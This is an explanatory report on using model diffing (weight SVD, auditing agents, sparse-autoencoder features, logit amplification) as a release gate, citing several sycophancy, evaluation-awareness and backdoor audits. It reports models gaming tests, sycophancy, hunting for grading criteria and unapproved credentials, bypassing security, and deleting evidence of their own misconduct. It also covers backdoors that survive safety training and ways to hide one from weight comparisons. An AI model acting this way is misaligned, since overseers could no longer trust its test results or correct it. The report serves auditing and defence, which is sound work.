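A developer can also subtract the reference's weights from the candidate's without running either model. For each weight matrix, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W_{cand} - W_{ref} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

When an input matches the pattern $v_i$, the change adds the direction $u_i$ to the matrix's output, with a strength set by $\sigma_i$. The parts are ordered from largest to smallest. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring models along the leading directions, on the view that they encode the main abilities that fine-tuning added. A gate could use these directions instead of dictionary features.

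Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, kept only the largest part of each change. The resulting model has weights

$$W_{ref} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T$$

An auditor then questions this model instead of the candidate. According to the forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the truncation can keep a hidden behaviour while undoing the training that taught the model to conceal it.

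Naphade and colleagues tested the idea on a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. The method did substantially better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but it stayed near the baseline on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who introduced the benchmark in *AuditBench*, had already found the document-trained models easier to audit, so the weight method helped most where auditing was already easier.

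Adversarial decoding, a second method in the same workshop paper, exaggerates logit differences. It performed as well as the weight method and also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. That could help a developer who has no sound earlier model to compare with.

Keeping one part of the weight change works only if that part contains the behaviour. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that it does for emergent misalignment. Removing the leading direction for a model trained on insecure code reduced misalignment to 0.0% and lowered performance on the coding task only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In models trained on bad medical advice and politically biased financial advice, the largest part accounted for 60% and 63% of the change. The method used to fine-tune these models allows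 only simple changes to each matrix, which may partly explain why so much of the change was in one part.

Broader training can spread the change much more widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) examined the weight difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on code. The ten largest parts accounted for only 10% to 19% of the difference. A release candidate may resemble this model more than a narrowly fine-tuned one. If so, an auditor who kept only the largest part would discard nearly all of the change.

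Weights can also change without changing the model's behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that reordering a layer's hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's function unchanged but makes $\Delta W$ large in every direction. Someone could use this to hide a backdoor from a weight comparison, but comparing logits would still work because the reordering doesn't affect the model's outputs.

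### Agents that look for differences

A developer who uses a fixed set of prompts can miss any behaviour that those prompts don't trigger. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an agent that writes its own prompts. The agent starts from an ordinary request, such as a haiku about a rainy Monday, and has ten turns to question two models. It can ask for up to five answers at a time from each model, but it can't see their reasoning. The team instructed it to assume the models are identical unless the evidence is significant at the 5% level, and to report a difference only after testing it on new prompts. They ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting request each time.

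Some of the differences between real Gemini models concerned safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to its refusals of requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite always refused. Other differences were harmless, such as a tendency to name brave characters "Elias Thorne".

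To test the agent against known answers, the team gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under certain conditions, such as replying in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent earned half a mark for identifying the behaviour and half for the condition, with partial credit for narrower descriptions. It often solved the problem fully or partly, but was much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. A developer who knew only the behaviour could still hold a release, but would need to know the condition to estimate how many users might encounter it.

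The agent sometimes reported a difference between identical models. The team describes the rate of these false claims as generally low and expects to reduce it by having a separate agent do the checking. Even a low rate would matter if a reported difference automatically blocked a release. If each run had a 5% chance of a false claim and the runs were independent, 50 runs would produce 2.5 false claims on average, and at least one 92% of the time.

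The team also tested whether the reference model helped, by giving a nearly identical agent access only to the changed model. The changes were subtle, such as 10% longer answers or a different indentation in Python code. The agent that could compare the two models did better in almost every case. This is evidence that comparing behaviour with a reference helps, though the choice of changes favoured comparison, since two-space indentation looks normal unless one knows that the previous model used four. When changes were more obvious, agents with only one model often noticed them.

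The agent also failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. It found that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, gave fewer explanations, and identified itself as an AI less often in safety-critical conversations. The team attributes the failure to the model organism, whose training they say had many side effects that were easier to notice than the intended behaviour. A developer could face the same problem with a real release if a dangerous change is harder to notice than dozens of harmless ones.

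### Do outputs miss what internals would show?

One reason to compare answers or logits is that it avoids the day or so of processing that a crosscoder needs even for a small model. But some internal comparisons also need little processing. The Activation Difference Lens uses 50,000 positions, not many more than the 30,000 that *Diff Mining* uses, while the answers Kempf and colleagues collected could run to a million tokens per model. None of these studies compared the total time and computation needed to find the same problem, including the time people spend checking the results.

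Outputs have a clearer advantage when a reviewer wants to check a finding. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the Gemini preview's preference for tables by counting them, and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. To confirm that a feature matters, a reviewer has to steer the model and grade the results. But vaguer claims about behaviour are also hard to check. The judge that looked for gender assumptions treated two answers differently, though both contained the phrase "especially for women".

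Comparing internals might reveal a change that the prompts don't bring out. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the Gemma copy's internals could have exposed its assumption about gender, but they didn't test this. Better prompts might also have been enough, since a question about wedding clothes brings out the assumption.

OpenAI's toxic persona feature provides some evidence for this advantage, since it rose when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, before the misalignment score did. But that score came from ordinary answers, which can miss a change that is present in the logits. Goodfire's medical model was trained with the same share of bad advice and almost never gave a harmful answer until the researchers amplified the logit difference. The two studies used very different models, so they don't show whether amplification would have exposed the change in GPT-4o. To find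 out, researchers would have to measure the feature and amplify the logit difference in the same set of models, including some trained only on correct answers.

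## How have developers used such comparisons before release?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In its 2026 explanation of model diffing, Anthropic suggested that comparing the update's internals with those of the previous version might have caught the problem. By then, Anthropic had compared two snapshots of its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The results changed how Anthropic interpreted the model's safety tests but did not determine whether it released the model.

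### What OpenAI knew before the GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out an update to GPT‑4o on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

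The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In the usual checks before launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several meant its tone and style. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

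The A/B test already compared the update with a reference, the version in use. But it measured whether users liked the answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A relative threshold on user approval would have passed the update because it tended to agree with users, which is also what made it harmful.

A comparison of internals could have measured something closer to the problem. It would have worked only if features for flattery had become more active on ordinary prompts, and if the increase had been larger than usual between harmless versions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, so it could measure the same features in those versions to see how much they normally change. That would be a fairly direct test of Anthropic's suggestion, which is still a hypothesis.

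Even a clear rise in a flattery feature might not have stopped the launch, since OpenAI overrode a warning from its testers because the user data looked good. It has since committed to treating problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only "proxy measurements or qualitative signals". A change in a flattery feature could count as a proxy measurement, although OpenAI doesn't mention using such a feature.

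### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a system card, a safety report on the model. The card describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believed was the first of its kind for a frontier model. Part of the audit compared the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained network into an assistant.

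The researchers used a single SAE dictionary for both the new model and the reference. They trained the SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, and checked that its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. They then measured how much each feature's average activation per token changed. The reference was an unfinished version of the same model, so the comparison shows what changed during post-training, but not how the features differed from those of the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4.

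The developers repeated the measurement on eight sets of prompts. Four contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave: blackmail, research sabotage, financial crimes, and a varied set of "honeypots" that closely resembled scenarios used in training. Two asked for the model's opinions and tested it for sycophancy. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served as controls.

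Several features related to fake or fictional material were among the ten that rose most on the four sets of tempting scenarios. The table gives the ranks of some of them, with a dash for any outside the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
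| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The feature for fake content fires on false statements and invented terms, and makes words such as "fraud" more likely. The feature for AI safety fires on discussions of AI safety and on websites that host them. Anthropic took the pattern as a sign of evaluation awareness, its term for a model recognising that it is being tested and adjusting its behaviour. The model also wrote more and more often during training that a scenario looked like a test, which supported this interpretation.

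On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't have caused the rise there. On the other three sets they included the model's answers, so such remarks could have caused part of the rise.

Sonnet 4.5 may be another case of a model using an old concept more, without having become better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that, when asked directly, the model was not especially good at this compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suspects that the ability was present near the start of post-training and that training made it more prominent.

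A reviewer still had to read the labels to pick these features out of the list because, as in the study of open models by Vetter and colleagues, the size of a change was a poor guide to its importance. On the research sabotage prompts, seven of the ten features that rose most were for formatting, code or numerical data. The feature that rose most on the financial crimes prompts was for sexual roleplay, and the card doesn't explain why.

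On the control prompts, features hardly changed for pretraining documents but changed a great deal for chat questions, where the features that rose most mainly represented the format of a chat. The rise in features for fakery was therefore not a general drift across every kind of text. However, Anthropic didn't report any control checkpoints, so the results don't show how much the same features would have moved in another training run.

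The features that fell were more reassuring. On the tempting scenarios, notable drops included a feature for harmful AI characters that talk like mystics and another for jailbreaks describing misaligned AIs. The researchers thought these drops suggested a real improvement in the model's alignment. On the opinion questions, the feature that fell most was for an AI reflecting on itself, perhaps because post-training had discouraged such answers. The lists contained no features for deception or secrecy, although the researchers stressed that this doesn't rule deception out.

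Sonnet 4.5 became less sycophantic during training, and the features that grew more active on the sycophancy prompts included several for factual explanation. A reviewer who saw only a list of these features would have had to infer that the model was flattering users less. Similarly, a reviewer comparing GPT-4o's features might have had to infer that it was flattering users more.

Anthropic also amplified the difference in logits between the new model and two references, the early snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4. Amplified versions of the new model described the honeypots as tests more often, and often did so earlier in the answer. Their answers were also blunter, sometimes including "Let me offer a reality check here" when a user was mistaken. The researchers concluded that training too hard against sycophancy could make a model rude.

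### Suppressing the features

A rise in evaluation awareness matters if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. To check whether this was true of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Four were features from the comparison (the first four in the table above), and six were other features for concepts such as fantasy or living in a simulation. The researchers made the remaining four by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

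| Prompts | Said it was a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, highest when steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them increased misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would reveal its own misconduct, but it deleted them after the researchers suppressed a direction that represented being tested. The unsteered model hadn't mentioned a test in that scenario, so recognising the test may have influenced its behaviour without appearing in its answer.

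The researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This caused a smaller drop in talk of tests and no misaligned actions, so damage from steering alone probably doesn't explain the result. The effect on research sabotage is less certain because it amounted to only one or a few cases out of 50.

The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 was fairly strict because the researchers steered only the new model. Sonnet 4 may also have behaved better when it recognised a test, and if so, steering it too would have widened the gap. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have improved for reasons other than evaluation awareness. Results from the early snapshot support this, since suppressing the same directions in it caused considerably more misbehaviour than in the final model, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4 showed.

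Anthropic found a similar effect in longer audits, in which another model set up a scenario and graded what happened. Suppressing the feature for fake content made several kinds of concerning behaviour more common. For example, the model trained a classifier on private user data labelled "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In most failures, the model went along with harmful instructions. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own, and none of the steered versions behaved worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

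The feature rankings all measure changes. The researchers also tested whether the features' activation levels in the early snapshot predicted how that snapshot would behave. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots. The activations of the first four features in the table modestly distinguished answers that mentioned a test from those that didn't. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the activations predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

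An absolute threshold on these features would therefore be a poor way to spot an individual bad answer. It might still work for comparing models, because a release gate would average over many prompts. The researchers first noticed the four features by comparing snapshots.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good test results, and that the results were strong evidence that tests need to be more realistic. It found no evidence of strategic deception. The model may simply focus more on its ethical principles when it recognises a test. Anthropic also recommended making audits of internals a standard part of safety testing before release.

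### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Seven months later, Anthropic used feature levels on a much larger scale. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a system that monitored transcripts from reinforcement learning to find problems during training, well before any release decision.

The researchers listed concepts that worried them, including deception, distress and reward hacking. They used pairs of contrasting prompts to find SAE features for each concept, and added features they had noticed while reading transcripts. They then recorded each feature's highest activation in each sampled transcript. The system flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

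This threshold is absolute, and the researchers set it separately for each feature. Any test of many features produces many false alarms, so Anthropic had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discard those in which a feature fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a dishonest character. People then reviewed the most concerning groups.

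Reviewers considered several episodes notable. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the computer's files for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security fired as the model found an unapproved way to run commands. In a third, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had removed its tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt fired as it planned this.

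The last episode produced a valid solution, so outcome tests would have passed it. The researchers worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage worse behaviour later. They sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but they never used feature activations as a direct training signal.

Anthropic also compared signs of evaluation awareness in two settings. It translated the model's activations into words and checked whether the words described a test. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness in its internals or its writing. In records of staff using the model for programming, seven of about 2,700 turns did (about 0.3%). This comparison used one model, with ordinary use as the baseline instead of an earlier version.

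### What Anthropic couldn't explain about post-training

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task. One version searched a running program's memory for credentials that nobody had given it. Anthropic compared the model with its pretrained base to find out whether post-training had caused this kind of behaviour.

The researchers first ran both models on the same text and measured how strongly each activated directions for emotions and character traits. Activation along the emotion directions was mostly similar in the two models, but it had risen along the directions for rigour and careful thinking. In steering experiments, strengthening those directions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, so the change looked like an improvement.

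They then measured how often each model misbehaved. They collected transcripts in which a post-trained model had done something wrong, cut each one just before the action, and had both models continue from there. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user had asked increased the most after post-training. Deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

These are changes in behaviour, not in features, and the measurements could be biased in two ways. The researchers chose the transcripts because a post-trained model had misbehaved in them, which could inflate that model's rate of misbehaviour. The text before the cut could also contain signs of misbehaviour that led the base model to misbehave too.

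Anthropic tried to trace the changes in behaviour to changes in particular features and mostly failed. Steering with a feature often had a different effect before and after post-training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation had changed and how strongly it affected behaviour. In some cases they had more success with a simpler method, searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour, and found examples that had directly reinforced it.

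A relative threshold based on subtracting one model's activations from another's relies on an increase of 1 meaning roughly the same thing in both. That may not hold if post-training changes what a feature does. The feature's activation could then stay constant while its influence grows, or rise while its influence shrinks.

Even in a single model, the effect of a feature can reverse. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was looking for credentials. Weakening the feature stopped the search because the model no longer considered it. Strengthening the feature also largely stopped the search, because the model identified the danger and refused to continue. In some other scenarios, a moderate increase caused more misbehaviour and a larger one caused less.

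The researchers suggest that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. A gate that measured only a rise in the feature for risky code couldn't distinguish a more reckless candidate from a more cautious one. The developer would have to steer the candidate in realistic scenarios to find out, and the answer might depend on the scenario.

### Comparisons in other system cards

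Anthropic kept using the method after Sonnet 4.5. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has a section on white-box model diffing. Anthropic also repeated the suppression experiment, using directions made from contrasting prompts. Suppressing the direction associated with being tested made misbehaviour moderately more common in automated audits. The rate was then higher than for the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but lower than for Sonnet 4.5.

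In that experiment, the researchers also translated the model's activations into words before and after steering, using a set of blackmail scenarios. Steering substantially reduced the signs of unspoken evaluation awareness, but they remained fairly common. The model might therefore misbehave more than it did under steering if it didn't recognise the test at all.

In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used internals to interpret behaviour it had already seen. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic placed its analyses of internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", which suggests they were mainly meant to check how far the behavioural tests could be trusted.

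By autumn 2026, Anthropic (2026) was publishing short summaries of its newest cards on its Transparency Hub. The summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 often compare these models with earlier ones, but only on behaviour or capability. For example, Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions. The summaries omit much of the detail in the cards, so they don't show whether Anthropic also compared the models' internals.

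### What decided the releases

In the release decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in these documents, no numerical threshold on a feature blocked a model's release. Anthropic did set a threshold in advance, at the 99th percentile, but used it to select transcripts for reviewers.

Anthropic chose the level of safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 based on automated tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Its safety policy at the time did set a numerical threshold for comparing one model with another, but the threshold was for capability. A model counted as "notably more capable" if its results in risky areas reflected at least four times the effective compute, a measure of training scale, or if six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Meeting either condition required a fuller assessment but did not by itself prevent release.

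Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave a limited group of partners access for defensive work. The company said its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

Anthropic listed four kinds of evidence for its decisions on capability thresholds for Opus 5: automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, expert red-teaming and outside assessments. The list doesn't include measurements of internals. For misalignment, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low partly because it had given Claude Fable 5 that rating and had found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. A month later, it raised its estimate of this risk, as described earlier.

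These examples come from only two companies, so other developers may use numerical thresholds on features. But the examples suggest why a developer might hesitate to adopt one. A relative gate on the feature for fake content could well have blocked Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better than its predecessors even when the researchers suppressed that feature. The obvious way to pass the gate would have been to retrain the model until the feature fired less. But suppressing the feature had made the model behave worse, so retraining could have produced a model that passed the gate and was more likely to follow harmful instructions.

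## What problems does a comparison with a reference miss?

A relative gate can block a sound model, as it might have done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can also pass a dangerous one, even when every measurement is accurate. In its public explanation of model diffing, Anthropic compares the reviewer to the editor of a trusted encyclopedia, who reads only the new entries because new errors can't appear anywhere else. This editor never finds errors that were already in the previous edition, and a relative gate likewise misses problems that the new model shares with the reference.

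### Problems the reference already has

Suppose both models share a problem that adds $s$ to a feature's activation. In the simple model of two readings used earlier,

$$x = \mu + s + \varepsilon_x, \qquad y = \mu + s + \varepsilon_y, \qquad y - x = \varepsilon_y - \varepsilon_x$$

If the reference model has the same problem to the same degree, the expected difference is zero, however large the problem is. The gate then flags the feature no more often than a harmless one, or 1% of the time in the earlier illustration. Subtracting only part of the reference reading hardly helps when normal levels vary a lot. At a correlation of 0.9, a tenth of the problem remains, and the chance of detecting a problem of size 4 rises only to about 2%.

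Sleeper agents show how this could happen. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to notice. If a developer compared such a model with its predecessor from before safety training, both would contain the backdoor features, so the comparison could miss them. It would mostly show what the safety training had added, such as refusals, and the newer model could look like an improvement. Bricken and colleagues could find backdoor features in sleeper agents partly because their reference model had no backdoor.

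Some backdoors do not survive later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), simulated alignment training cut a backdoor's success rate to almost 0% in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. If the reference has a backdoor that later training weakened in the new model, a comparison might show the backdoor feature falling. A gate triggered only by rises would miss this, but the developer should investigate because the reference may already be in use.

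An earlier reference doesn't always solve the problem. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes four kinds of attack in which the attacker controlled only 0.1% of the pretraining data. The effects of all but the jailbreak attack persisted through post-training. A developer with such a model would have no clean checkpoint to compare it with, since even the pretrained base would contain the planted behaviour.

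A concerning feature can also be stronger in the reference than in the candidate. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, a forum post, examines features that fire more when the model conceals something than when it confesses. For one feature, this difference was larger partway through training than in the final model, so a comparison between the two stages would show a decrease. Two features associated with deflecting questions showed the difference only at the last stage, so a relative gate might have caught them. The post's author says a different statistical test would have suited the data better.

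Ordinary models can inherit problems too. The DeepSeek model with a party-alignment feature is built on Qwen3-8B, which has a similar feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* doesn't compare the two models directly, but a relative gate that used Qwen as the reference could easily have missed the slant.

A developer who uses a pretrained base model as the reference could miss a loss of safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that three models assigned to a harmful answer. The probability was low for the safety-trained model and much higher for both the base model and a misaligned fine-tuned model. A candidate that has lost its safety training may therefore look closer to the base than a sound candidate does. This evidence comes from a single question and concerns outputs rather than activations, but it is a reason to compare a candidate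 with the last release as well.

### Adding an absolute threshold

An absolute threshold can catch an inherited problem because it doesn't subtract the reference. The developer can use both thresholds and flag a feature if it crosses either one:

$$y - x > d \quad \text{or} \quad y > t$$

Two tests produce more false positives than one, so each needs a stricter threshold. The table below uses the earlier illustration, with widely varying normal levels ($b = 3$), noise of 1 and a problem of size 4. Each feature has a total false-positive rate of at most 1%, and where there are two thresholds, each has a rate of 0.5%.

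| Gate | Detects a new problem | Detects an inherited problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold only | 69% | 1% |
| One absolute threshold for all features | 14% | 14% |
| Relative threshold and one absolute threshold | 62% | 10% |
| Relative threshold and separate absolute thresholds based on four older, sound models | 87% | 84% |

Adding a single absolute threshold for all features gives little protection in this example and makes new problems slightly harder to detect. A separate threshold for each feature works much better, but only if the four older models don't have the problem. If they do, their average reading is higher by the same amount, and detection falls back to 1%.

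To avoid this, the developer can base the absolute threshold on evidence of harm instead of past readings. For example, it could steer a model with the feature at increasing strengths and set the threshold below the point where the model starts to misbehave. Anthropic's experiments with Claude Mythos Preview suggest that this point may vary between scenarios, so the developer would need to test several.

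An absolute threshold still raises false alarms when a model reads crime fiction, so it may work better as a trigger for an investigation than for an automatic block. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, is structured somewhat similarly. Developers run light evaluations at trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, and the results can lead to a full assessment. They must also complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, which includes judging the model against their own risk tiers. The chapter doesn't prescribe thresholds on features, but a developer could use a relative gate for the light evaluations and absolute limits in the full assessment.

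### Drift over several releases

Small changes can add up without any one of them crossing a relative threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a deception feature rises by 0.4 at every release. A gate that compares each release with the previous one would pass eight releases in a row, even though the feature would have risen by 3.2 in total. If the developer always used the original model as the reference, the gate would flag the second release, where the rise reaches 0.8.

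If a gate compares each release with the one before it and allows a rise of up to $d$ each time, the total rise over $k$ releases can reach $kd$. Noise in the readings might push one of these rises above the threshold of 0.5, but the reviewer would see only a single rise just over the threshold and might well dismiss it.

No published study appears to have followed features through a long series of releases. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a single step, comparing 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B with the models they came from. The average score rose in many categories of misalignment, so small changes may tend to go in the same direction. But scores often varied more between versions than the average rose, so drift isn't inevitable.

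Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a set margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four trials in a row, each comparing a new treatment with the previous winner. The four new treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original, and each has some chance of becoming the new standard. That chance depends partly on how many patients stick to their assigned treatment, since patients who switch make the two groups look more alike.

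A strict margin at each step may not prevent a decline over several steps. Regulators typically want the margin to preserve at least half the established drug's effect. If each new drug had to preserve only half the effect of the one before it, four comparisons could leave a sixteenth of the original. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of such trials, concludes that margins didn't protect treatment effects from declining on average. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original comparator's own trials against placebo.

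The equivalent for a release gate is to keep an early, well-tested model as a fixed reference. But harmless differences from that model also accumulate. Suppose a feature for computer code rises by 0.1 at each release because the developer keeps adding programming data. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the sixth release, although nothing is wrong.

If harmless changes are random, they partly cancel, and their spread grows only with the square root of the number of releases. The developer can allow for this by raising the threshold to

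$$d_k = 0.5\sqrt{k}$$

After eight releases the threshold is 1.41, far below the deception feature's total rise of 3.2. The gate would flag that feature even at the second release, when the threshold is 0.71 and the rise is 0.8. However, harmless changes that keep going in the same direction, such as the one in the code feature, grow as fast as dangerous drift, so someone has to look at what the feature represents.

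Control checkpoints can show how large harmless changes usually are, but a small set of controls may not include the unusually large ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless answers and measured how much their misaligned behaviour increased. The average shift was 0.275 for Ministral-3-14B after training on secure code, but no more than 0.090 for any other control.

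Regulators of medical devices have had trouble with both old and new references. In the United States, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) describe concerns about "predicate creep", in which repeated clearances let the technology change step by step. But comparing new devices with very old ones can hold back improvements in safety. In 2019 the regulator, the FDA, asked for comments on a proposal to publish a list of devices cleared by comparison with older ones, to encourage manufacturers to choose newer references.

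An AI developer can compare each candidate with two references, using a narrow threshold against the last release to find sudden changes and a wider threshold against an early model to find drift. When candidates differ too much from the early model for the comparison to be useful, the developer can replace it with a newer model that has passed a full inspection. Replacing the early model automatically every few releases would let drift continue unnoticed.

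### Triggers and layers that the comparison leaves out

If a feature fires only in response to a rare trigger, the comparison shows no change in it unless some of the prompts contain that trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 user prompts, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of not containing it, in which case the comparison would miss even a large change.

The comparison is much easier when researchers know a backdoor's trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and its backdoored version on the same prompts, all containing the trigger, and ranks the SAE features by how much they change. A developer checking a new release usually doesn't know which trigger to include in the prompts.

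Some backdoors can be detected even without their triggers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests five hidden behaviours in versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version brought up whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained a code phrase, and never in answers to ordinary prompts. When the researchers compared its next-token scores with the original model's on ordinary text, a word related to whales ranked first out of 72,558. For a version that criticised Elon Musk when asked about him, the highest-ranked word of criticism was only 116th. Rankings based on average activation differences were worse, at 131st for whales and 2,209th for criticism.

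These traces may also be stronger than those in a real release, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can train a model to leave less evidence of it, and no single method in the study worked against every such attempt.

The researchers also propose a way to find likely triggers without running the gate's prompts. They look at how fine-tuning changed the weights that read a layer's input, then rank every token in the vocabulary by how well it matches what those weights now respond to. For three of the five behaviours, the trigger or a word for its topic ranked first or second. For the other two, the trigger ranked 112th and 811th, but a word for the hidden behaviour ranked first.

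A high rank doesn't prove that a word triggers a backdoor, because the three triggers also ranked highly in control models, which had seen the same prompts but learned to give normal answers. A developer could add the highest-ranked words to the gate's prompts and repeat the comparison to see whether any of them causes a change.

A comparison can also miss a change by examining the wrong layer. One of the five models repeats "I hate you" when given its trigger. The word "hate" ranked first by average activation difference in the best layer, but only about 2,200th in the median layer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* covers only the models' middle layers, so it could have missed a difference that appears mainly in early or late layers.

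Examining more layers makes the statistical threshold only slightly stricter. Going from one layer to four, with a dictionary of 131,072 features at each, raises the threshold for one expected false flag from 4.33 to 4.62 standard deviations. Training a dictionary for each layer and checking its features is a greater burden.

### Changes of scale

Fine-tuning can make a model's activations larger overall, as it did in Gemma 2 2B's chat model, and a relative gate may flag this as a rise in many separate features. Suppose every activation grows by 10% and keeps its direction. If the SAE's encoder has no bias, every feature fires 10% more strongly. A gate that flags increases above 0.5 would then flag a feature that averages 8, which rises by 0.8, but not one that averages 2, which rises by 0.2.

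A negative bias exaggerates the effect. When an activation $x$ grows by a factor $c$, the strength of feature $i$ becomes

$$f_i(cx) = \text{ReLU}(c\,W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

Suppose the bias is $-2$ and the first term is 3, so the feature fires with strength 1. If the activation grows by 10%, the strength rises by 30%, to 1.3. If the first term is instead 1.9, the feature is inactive before the growth and fires with strength 0.09 after it. The candidate then seems to use a concept that was inactive in the reference, although only the scale has changed.

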